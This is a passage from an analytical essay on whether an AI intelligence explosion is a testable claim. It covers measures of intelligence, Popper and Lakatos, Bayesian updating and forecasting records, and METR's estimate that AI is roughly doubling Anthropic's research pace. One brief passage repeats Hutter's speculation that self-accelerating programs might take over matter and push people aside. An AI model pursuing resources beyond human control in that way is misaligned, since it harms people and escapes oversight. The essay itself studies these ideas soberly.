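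### Is there a ladder?

Riemer and Peter gave Altman two reasons why we are not in a singularity. The first is that current models can't make themselves smarter. A language model's billions of internal numbers stay fixed after training, and the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from it. Riemer and Peter accept that models help generate training data and write code, but people still start each round of improvement.

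Good's argument, however, requires a machine to design a better one, not to alter itself. An engineer can design a faster computer without thinking any faster afterwards. It is more relevant that people still start each round, because that could slow the process. How much it does so is a factual question.

Riemer and Peter's second reason is conceptual. Human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, and a model has no body or needs. A model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes and can draft a contract better than nearly all people, yet it fails at some things any child can do. They conclude that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They think people imagine one because machines talk like us.

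The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many kinds of goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Anyone who wants a single score has to choose weights, and other weights can be just as reasonable. This affects the intelligence explosion because intelligence can't grow exponentially without a scale to measure it on.

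The choice can greatly change how intelligent we judge a machine to be, even when its abilities stay the same. Suppose a machine is ten times as good as a person at mathematics and a tenth as good at handling objects. If we average the two scores, the machine is about five times as intelligent as the person. If we multiply them, the two are equal. If we judge by the weaker ability, the machine is a tenth as intelligent.

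Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also weakens the example of the child. They point out that we don't doubt human intelligence just because optical illusions fool us, and that we can likewise infer little about a machine's general abilities from its strange mistakes. High scores on an IQ test are equally weak evidence of those abilities.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had earlier complained that any measure people devise will favour human abilities. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it doesn't help people choose between several measures they care about equally.

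Tests can show whether different abilities rise together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single underlying score typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their results. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same analysis to 19 language models and five tests, and found that one score accounted for 90% of the variation. The figure was 75% for 156 models and ten tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 79% for the most advanced models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). By this measure, abilities rise together more closely in language models than in people.

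These figures probably make the ladder look firmer than it is. As Krakauer notes, later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, which pushes the correlations up. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, though they have little to do with each other. Many of the tests also overlap. Krakauer's figure fell from a peak of 92% to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to build models that reason step by step, but that group included only four models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single rating that predicts its test scores well, but it also describes a second pattern, in which some models are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

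So language models can be roughly ranked on the tasks developers usually test. None of these analyses includes people in the ranking, which was Riemer and Peter's point.

### Would anyone notice?

Hutter asked whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world. If faster computers sped up everything in that world equally, including the inhabitants' thoughts, the inhabitants would notice no change within it. If they could see out, the real world would appear to slow down. People watching from outside would see the programs speed up until no recording could keep pace. These observers might not recognize intelligence in what they saw, since perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither side experiences one, and compared it to a tree that falls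 with nobody there to hear it.

Part of the difficulty is that speed and intelligence are different. A program that speeds up while its surroundings don't has longer to think about each decision, so it should decide better. Hutter suspected that this improvement has a limit, because the program eventually finishes thinking through all the information it has.

Another part is the choice of scale. Hutter and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it from 0 to 1. On that scale intelligence cannot explode, since no agent can score more than 1. But if we instead divide 1 by the distance from a perfect score, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and a perfect score becomes infinite. Hutter discussed this rescaling for chess and found the original scale more plausible there, but added that among nearly perfect competitors a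 tiny advantage might still decide who survives.

The puzzle matters less in practice than it seems to. There would be a period before the programs became incomprehensible, and that is the period people are trying to forecast. Even later, the programs would need computers, which would have to be made out of matter. If the programs kept converting more matter into computers, Hutter wrote, people would soon be competing with them for resources and would probably have to flee. People would notice this, though they might be unable to tell whether intelligence was behind it, and the threat would matter more to them than that question.

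### Measuring research instead

The objections to a scale of intelligence are much weaker if the singularity claim doesn't mention intelligence. Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, and notes that defenders may not need it. The definition in *rebooting the singularity* doesn't use it.

A suitable version of the claim would be that AI will do more and more of the research on AI, and that improvements of a fixed size will come at shorter and shorter intervals. One such improvement could be halving the computation needed to reach a given score on a given test. Computation can be counted in agreed units, so researchers could measure this without deciding what intelligence is. Progress is speeding up if successive halvings take 12, nine and seven months, and slowing down if they take 12, 14 and 17 months.

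This version leaves out a claim that the hypothesis Thorstad attacks requires, which is that machines will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That claim can't be stated without a scale of intelligence, so the conceptual objections seriously weaken the strong hypothesis but affect the weak one very little.

The lack of a single scale of intelligence also creates a practical problem. Chalmers's version of the argument about programming ability works only if other abilities improve along with programming. In Krakauer's data, scores on a coding test had almost no correlation with scores on a difficult test of general knowledge (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The sample was small, and most of the other pairs of tests correlated strongly. But if the same were true of coding and medicine, machines could become vastly better at programming without becoming better at curing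 disease.

### Sorting the questions

No measurement of research would settle whether machines could be conscious or whether we should want a singularity. Hutter thought the second answer "necessarily subjective". He expected people to value an individual life less once copying a digital person became as easy as copying a file. We could test that prediction by observation, but that would not settle whether it would be wrong to delete the copies.

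The table sorts the main questions in the dispute by the kind of reason that could settle them.

| Question | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do improvements in AI come at shorter and shorter intervals? | Empirical | Timing improvements of a fixed size |
| Do innovations outpace bottlenecks? | Empirical | Records of research effort and results, though these settle only the past |
| How far ahead can people forecast technology? | Empirical | Scoring old forecasts by how far ahead they looked |
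| Can a machine do all the work of a human AI researcher? | Empirical | Giving a machine the work |
| Do a machine's abilities rise together? | Empirical | Testing models of the same age on very different tasks |
| What counts as a singularity? | Conceptual | Choosing a definition and keeping to it |
| Is there one scale for human and machine intelligence? | Conceptual, but partly dependent on the facts about abilities | A reason to prefer one way of weighting tasks over its rivals |
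| Has intelligence exploded if nobody can recognize it as intelligence? | Conceptual | A decision about what the words mean |
| Could a machine be conscious? | Metaphysical | Philosophical argument and a good theory of consciousness; performance alone would not be enough |
| Would a computer copy of a person be that person? | Metaphysical | Argument about personal identity |
| Would a singularity be good, and what risks are worth taking for it? | Evaluative | Moral and political argument, together with evidence about the likely consequences |

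## The argument that the claim can be tested

People who treat the singularity as an open hypothesis rely on the empirical questions in that table. They don't have to show that a singularity is coming, only that the claim can be tested, preferably before one would occur. Whether it can be tested depends largely on how it is worded.

### Some day, by 2045, or if

A claim with no date, such as "a singularity will happen some day", can be confirmed but never falsified. "All humans are mortal" has the same weakness, since anyone still alive at 110 might die next year. We still believe it because a stricter claim, that everyone dies before the age of 150, has held for billions of people, but the undated singularity claim has no comparable support.

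A deadline makes a claim falsifiable only if people will be able to tell whether the predicted event has happened. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecasts that by 2029 AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". The 2029 forecast is testable, because a single human task that no AI could do at the end of that year would refute it. The 2045 forecast is much harder to test, despite its date, because nobody has a unit in which one intelligence could be a billion times another.

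The word "may" also weakens a deadline. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". If 2027 ends without it, they won't have been wrong, because "may" allowed for that. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel is bolder in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), where he says he expects superintelligence by 2030 and admits that this is "a wild claim". Forecasters who are less sure can give a probability. One outcome can't refute a forecast of 20%, but a long record can. If someone gives 20% to each of fifty events, about ten should happen, and if thirty do, the forecasts were poor.

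The claim that progress will speed up if AI automates AI research doesn't depend on a date, and people can test it before any singularity because automation comes in stages. Suppose AI does a third of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research should then go about one and a half times as fast. If AI does half of the work, research should go twice as fast. If companies automate half the work and progress is no faster, that would count against the claim, unless the problems have become harder in the meantime. Researchers would have to estimate that separately.

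A conditional claim can't be tested if its condition never comes about, but AI companies have already handed some of the work to AI. The larger limitation is that a speed-up of one and a half times is not an explosion. It would confirm the first step of Good's argument but would not show whether the later steps get shorter.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

The claim "AI will soon make progress explode" can be tested only if someone specifies a quantity, a threshold, a date and a cause.

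"Progress" could mean patents, economic output or almost anything else. Intelligence is a poor measure of it, and in 2016 Eden still listed it as an open question whether anyone could prove that AIs were becoming more intelligent. Measuring the computation needed to train a model to a fixed score on a fixed test avoids that problem. The claim then becomes that this amount of computation will fall faster and faster.

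Suppose the claim requires four halvings in a row, with each after the first taking at most three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months, the others take at most 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months. Requiring four makes it less likely that a lucky discovery could satisfy the claim. The threshold also separates hyperbolic growth from exponential growth, in which every halving would take eight months. If the halving times kept shrinking by a quarter for ever, infinitely many halvings would fit into 32 months.

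The date is easy to add, for example the end of 2032. The cause is harder to establish, because companies could produce the same pattern for a while by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of spending, researchers could compare similar projects with and without help from AI, or use data from the years before automation to estimate how much extra spending speeds up research. People would still argue about such estimates.

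The finished claim is that the computation needed to reach a fixed score will halve four times in a row before the end of 2032, that each halving will take at most three-quarters as long as the one before, and that this will happen mainly because AI is doing the research.

Each detail gives the claim another way to fail, so the finished version is less probable than the vague one. Popper considered this a virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought a theory with more content is less probable and also easier to test. A believer might give a 60% chance to an intelligence explosion some day and only 10% to this version. If this version failed, the 60% might hardly change, and the believer could choose a later date. But if successive halvings took 8, 10, 13 and 17 months while AI did more and more of the research, the believer would also have to explain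 why the feedback was not working.

### Popper's argument against prophecy

Popper thought he could show by logic alone that nobody can predict the course of history. If he was right, forecasts of a singularity are unscientific however carefully people word them. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) takes the argument from the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*.

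1. What people come to know has a strong influence on history.
2. No scientific method can predict what people will come to know.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So a science of history that works like theoretical physics is impossible.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a science, fails.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that we cannot predict future knowledge. Popper's reason was that we "cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Anyone who had predicted the content of the theory of relativity in 1850 would have discovered it in 1850. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not foresee how people would learn to grow more food.

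Several writers have made this argument about AI. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, applies it to *AI 2027* and calls forecasting the growth of knowledge "impossible in principle". The blogger Christian Perone makes a more modest complaint in *The same old historicism, now on AI*. He doesn't mind people predicting a singularity but objects when they present the prediction as science, because an exponential curve that someone calls a law of history is still a personal opinion about the future.

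The forum post claims too much. Its writer predicts that AI will not cause long-term unemployment and will support human problem-solving instead of replacing it. Those outcomes also depend on what people discover, so if Popper's argument rules out *AI 2027*, it rules out the writer's forecasts too.

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but a forecast doesn't have to specify that content. A chip engineer in 1971 could not have described the chips of 2014, but could have predicted roughly how many transistors they would have. Similarly, someone can predict that the computation needed to reach a given score will halve within a year without knowing which idea will achieve it. Unforeseen discoveries also don't always change the outcome, and many made since 1971 had no effect on the number of transistors on a chip.

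Popper's reply to this was that a trend is not a law. It depends on conditions, and when they change it can stop or reverse, as population growth did. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he adds that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, won't help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. Humanity has only one history to observe, and it contains no earlier intelligence explosion. This is an equally good objection to calling a singularity inevitable and to calling one impossible, since the lack of a precedent doesn't show that it can't happen.

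Popper also exempted conditional predictions. McDonough notes that immediately after stating his argument, Popper granted that economists can say what will happen under certain conditions. Most predictions in physics are conditional too. Astronomers can predict an eclipse without an "if" only because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat, and neither is true of the AI industry. So Popper's argument counts against Kurzweil's claim that the law of accelerating returns makes the singularity inevitable, but not against the claim that progress will speed up if AI automates AI research.

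*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about a singularity on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and what he called prophecy, and that placement seems right. Anders Sandberg argued in a 2021 talk that Popper's critique "overshoots its goal". The abstract of *Popper vs macrohistory* (Sandberg, 2021) adds that people can study even the distant future in a falsifiable way.

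Vinge was closer to Popper than most believers are, because he thought nobody could foresee what superhuman minds would do. Someone who accepts his version can forecast the approach to a singularity but not life afterwards. Believers who call the singularity unpredictable and then describe the paradise that follows contradict themselves.

### Forecasts that people act on

Forecasts about society are also hard to test because people can read them and respond. McDonough points out that Marx's published account of capitalism's faults showed capitalists what to fix to prevent a revolution. A warning about AI could likewise prevent what it predicts. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic said that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and urged governments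 to act. If governments act and no explosion follows, the warning may still have been correct.

Chalmers's exception for "defeaters", such as disasters or a decision to stop, deals with this problem but creates another. If believers can decide afterwards what counts as a defeater, they can excuse any failure. They need to list the exceptions in advance and make them more specific than "unless something gets in the way", so that anyone can check whether they have occurred. One such exception would be governments limiting the computing power that companies may use for training.

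### Do believers or sceptics predict anything new?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are right not to abandon a theory at its first failure. In the nineteenth century, the planet Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomers Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Popper regarded this as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet. Every major theory has a "protective belt" of such extra assumptions, which scientists can change when a prediction fails.

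Lakatos judged changes to a theory by whether they led to new predictions that came true, so it isn't enough to ask whether people have made excuses. The prediction of Neptune was a success of this kind. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and Einstein later explained the orbit with a different theory of gravity.

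Believers in an intelligence explosion share the central idea that better AI speeds up the making of better AI. The dates and curves belong to the protective belt, the claims they can revise without giving up that idea. Some revisions save a forecast without predicting anything new, such as the defense that Vinge promised only the "means" to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves is better because it implies that a new technology will take over whenever an old one stalls, which people can check.

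Sceptics also have a protective belt. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, criticizes those who call today's systems fancy auto-complete or confidently predict that deep learning is about to "hit a wall". When AI then passes the predicted limit, the easiest way for sceptics to defend their view is to say that the achievement never required intelligence. By contrast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *On being wrong about AI* that once he saw evidence that a revolution in generative AI was coming, he changed his mind without trying to "invent convoluted reasons" for his earlier scepticism.

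The better sceptical arguments make predictions. If Thorstad is right that good ideas in AI are getting harder to find, each halving of the computation needed to reach a given score should take more research than the last. His prediction would be easier to refute if he said how much more. Believers could make a comparable prediction by saying how much faster research will go when AI does, say, half of it. Predicting rapid progress in AI no longer distinguishes the two sides, since most careful sceptics now expect it too.

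### What a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence can count for a claim without settling it, and Bayes's theorem shows by how much. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance, then sees evidence that is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 100 would be heading for an explosion and 900 would not. If the evidence appears in 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, it appears in 60 and 270 worlds respectively. An explosion is coming in 60 of those 330 worlds, so the estimate should rise from 10% to about 18%.

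If the evidence does not appear, 40 worlds remain in which an explosion is coming and 630 in which it isn't, so the chance falls to 6%. A test that could raise someone's confidence must also be able to lower it. Believers who count a fast year as support for an explosion but a slow year as irrelevant are doing the calculation incorrectly.

A second, independent piece of evidence of this strength would raise the chance from 18% to 31%, a third to 47% and a fourth to 64%. If one new model does well on four tests, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the results are not fully independent.

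### How forecasts since 2021 have fared

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to come due, four of which were about tests of AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI later achieved on each test.

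| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so this result alone would not show that the superforecasters had misjudged AI. But they underestimated AI progress on all four tests. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so the mistakes were not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

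The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Simon and Minsky, who expected far too much, support his view. In the 2022 tournament, however, both the experts and the superforecasters expected too little from AI, and the experts were less wrong. People with a financial interest in AI deserve some distrust, but the record doesn't show that AI forecasts are always exaggerated.

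The tournament also bears on Popper's warning about trends. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that assumed existing trends would continue. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The result supports extrapolating over two or three years, but it provides little evidence about a curve extended to 2045.

The Olympiad result should raise our confidence in an intelligence explosion much less than it should lower our confidence in slow progress. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave a 60% chance to slow progress in AI, 30% to fast progress without an explosion, and 10% to an explosion. Suppose also that a gold medal by 2025 had a 2% chance if progress was slow and a 30% chance in either other case. After the medal, slow progress falls to 9%, fast progress without an explosion rises to 68%, and an explosion rises to 23%.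 The explosion has become more than twice as likely, but fast progress without one is still three times as likely as an explosion. To separate those two, we need evidence about whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

Williams thinks the record favours the believers over many of their critics. His other example is a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams says it has "held up surprisingly well" and links to an assessment on LessWrong, a forum where many people share Kokotajlo's outlook. A detailed scenario that comes mostly true is more impressive than one lucky date. But people remember this scenario because it did well, and Kokotajlo's next one, *AI 2027*, soon turned out to predict somewhat faster progress than occurred.

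The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their views on long-term risks. We should therefore hesitate to trust someone about superintelligence because they were right about a mathematics competition. The finding is not conclusive, because the accuracy scores also covered subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on AI questions alone might be a better guide to whom to trust about AI. One of the tournament's next questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. One person's opinion is an odd measure of artificial general intelligence, but the question will have a clear answer.

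### Bengio's change of view

Early in 2022, Bengio read in the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and be a billion times smarter by mid-century. He answered in a blog post, "Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science", that there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions". Research can be stuck on a problem for decades, as physics has been in trying to unify its forces, or leap ahead after a breakthrough, as AI did with deep learning. He advised readers to be warier of a prediction the more precise it seemed, and compared people who give a date for superintelligence to Nostradamus. His advice is compatible with Popper's preference for precise claims, because a precise claim is both easier to test and more likely to be false.

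Bengio had doubts about how fast AI would advance and how far it could go, but he was confident that people would be able to build machines smarter than themselves, because the brain is a machine and computers can have more memory and fewer biases. He thought it far from certain that machines could become wildly more intelligent than people, because some problems become exponentially harder as they grow.

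ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023), Bengio recalls that he first looked for its failures and found some, but grew more and more impressed over the next month or two. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had believed that deliberate reasoning needed some missing ingredient, and had spent more than two years working on one. He had once put human-level AI "decades to centuries" away, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

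The new forecast is much easier to test than the old one, because human-level AI arriving before August 2028 or after August 2043 would count against it. It isn't clear that he had found the scientific basis that was missing in 2022. He had learned that his old estimate was probably wrong, but that alone doesn't provide a method for making a better one. He conceded in the same essay that nobody can rely on mathematical models of how research and politics will develop over a decade, and that AI researchers have to reason about this more as social scientists do.

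He answered that scientists and decision-makers should treat uncertainty differently. He cited the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who disagreed in 1939 about what caution required when there was perhaps a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Szilard's attitude makes sense when a mistake could be disastrous, but it gives no reason to raise the 10% estimate. The warning that Bengio joined in September 2026 avoids much of his earlier objection, because its central claim is about what automating AI research could cause, not about when.

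Other leading researchers still hold something like his old view. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that superintelligence was "not absurd" but was a science-fiction term that does harm when it dominates public debate. Bengio answered this kind of objection in 2023 by replying that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction. But so were domed cities and commuting by jet pack, which the psychologist Steven Pinker listed in 2008 as futures that never arrived (quoted in Perone). We can infer very little about whether something will happen from the fact that novelists imagined it first.

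### Speed and scale

Williams divides the believers' position into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that this faster progress will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. He observes that each claim combines a direction of change with a view about its speed and scale.

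Like Thorstad, he starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But he says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is conclusive. At most, they show that self-improvement will be slower than believers expect, that superintelligence will be less powerful and more uneven, and that society will change more gradually. The best of them do not dispute the direction of these changes. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers might be right, and that societies should give this possibility heavy weight in their decisions.

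He is right that no argument so far excludes an intelligence explosion, but the lack of a decisive argument against a claim is not evidence for it. Agreeing with believers about the direction of change is also a smaller concession than it seems, because the singularity claim is about speed and scale. If AI made research 5% faster, believers would be right about the direction, but there would be no singularity.

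The remaining disagreement can be tested by observation. Williams mentions a forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade, which is ten times the usual pace. A sceptic might expect AI to double the pace. An advance that would otherwise have taken five years would take six months if the forecast is right, and two and a half years if the sceptic is right.

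## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping with the research. This could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-time increase to a faster but steady pace. The outcome depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

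### The feedback loop and its threshold

In the simplest model of the feedback loop between AI and AI research, the outcome depends on the returns to research, *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in capability when cumulative research effort doubles. Assume that AI does all the research, that software twice as capable does it twice as fast, and that the first doubling of cumulative research effort takes 12 months.

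If *r* is 1.5, the software is then 2^1.5, or 2.83, times as capable, and research goes 2.83 times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last one, so it takes 2 / 2.83 = 0.71 times as long, or 8.5 months. In general, each doubling of research takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | First four doublings of research (months) | Capability after them, starting at 1 | Long-run result |
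|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 4 | Doublings keep slowing down, and capability grows linearly |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 16 | Growth is exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 64 | The formula reaches infinity after about 41 months |

Chips doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives the chip industry an *r* of about 5, so chips that did their own research would have taken off in the earlier example.

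For AI, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, as long as software efficiency is growing steadily, we can estimate *r* by dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of research effort. In most of the estimates they collect, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips a little over threefold. If research effort has therefore roughly tripled each year, *r* is between 1 and 2.1.

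These rough figures put *r* at or above the threshold. But research effort here includes both researchers and computing power, and better software supplies only the researchers.

### Limits on computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which requires chips. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. If a company added a million AI systems as researchers but no chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

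How much a limited supply of chips slows research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive while the number of chips stays the same. If every experiment needs labour and chips in fixed proportions, research doesn't speed up at all. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, research becomes √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If careful thought can replace nearly all experiments, research becomes almost ten times as fast.

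In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which of these assumptions is closest to the truth by looking at how AI companies respond when the relative prices of researchers and chips change. Both co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. When a reader on a forum for effective altruists asked about the middle assumption, Whitfill replied that it was "just an example". So the second most important number in the dispute, after *r*, is close to unknown.

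Cunningham and colleagues list other ways the loop could weaken. AI might lack the judgment to choose good research questions, or run short of good training data. It might also be able to improve only some parts of the software. Code that already runs at half a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. The economists therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. Revenue strengthens the loop, because better AI earns more money to spend on chips, though new chips take longer to arrive than new code.

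### What METR found

METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from mid-August to late October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026) restate this finding in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, writing that Anthropic's models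 improved about as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

The result depends on how METR does the analysis. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different treatments of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does. All of these figures are above 1, but 1.1 would be only a slight acceleration.

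METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's extra help, rather than 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

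METR's reasons for the 80% figure are mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so the public must rely almost entirely on METR's judgment on the two questions that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

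METR is a fairly credible source. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it disclosed that a member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also published findings that must have been unwelcome to the company. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

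The assessed improvement is in "well-specified tasks", which a computer can mark. In a March 2026 test summarized in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic checks. AI also could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" there.

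### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

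That reading is reasonable, but METR's figures don't quite establish it. The central estimate of 1.9 is slightly under two, and METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. If Anthropic improved faster than average during part of those 19 months, the threshold is higher than METR's comparison implies. However, a doubling that the company only expects also counts under the policy, and METR sees nothing that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

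Anthropic's statements have tended to lag behind outside estimates. METR reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. The company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below two but described a factor above two as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

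Outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so people who follow only public releases see a slower trend than the companies do.

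### One speed-up or two?

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. METR explained in January 2026 that a model with a five-hour time horizon can't necessarily work alone for five hours. Such a model usually finishes five-hour tasks much faster than a person would.

METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures, estimates that they now grow about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The growth rate has roughly doubled, much as it has on Anthropic's index. The analysis predicts that the rate will fall again in 2026 or 2027, because much of the extra speed came from companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement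 learning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts at problems. Once that spending is a large part of the budget, it can't keep growing faster than the budget.

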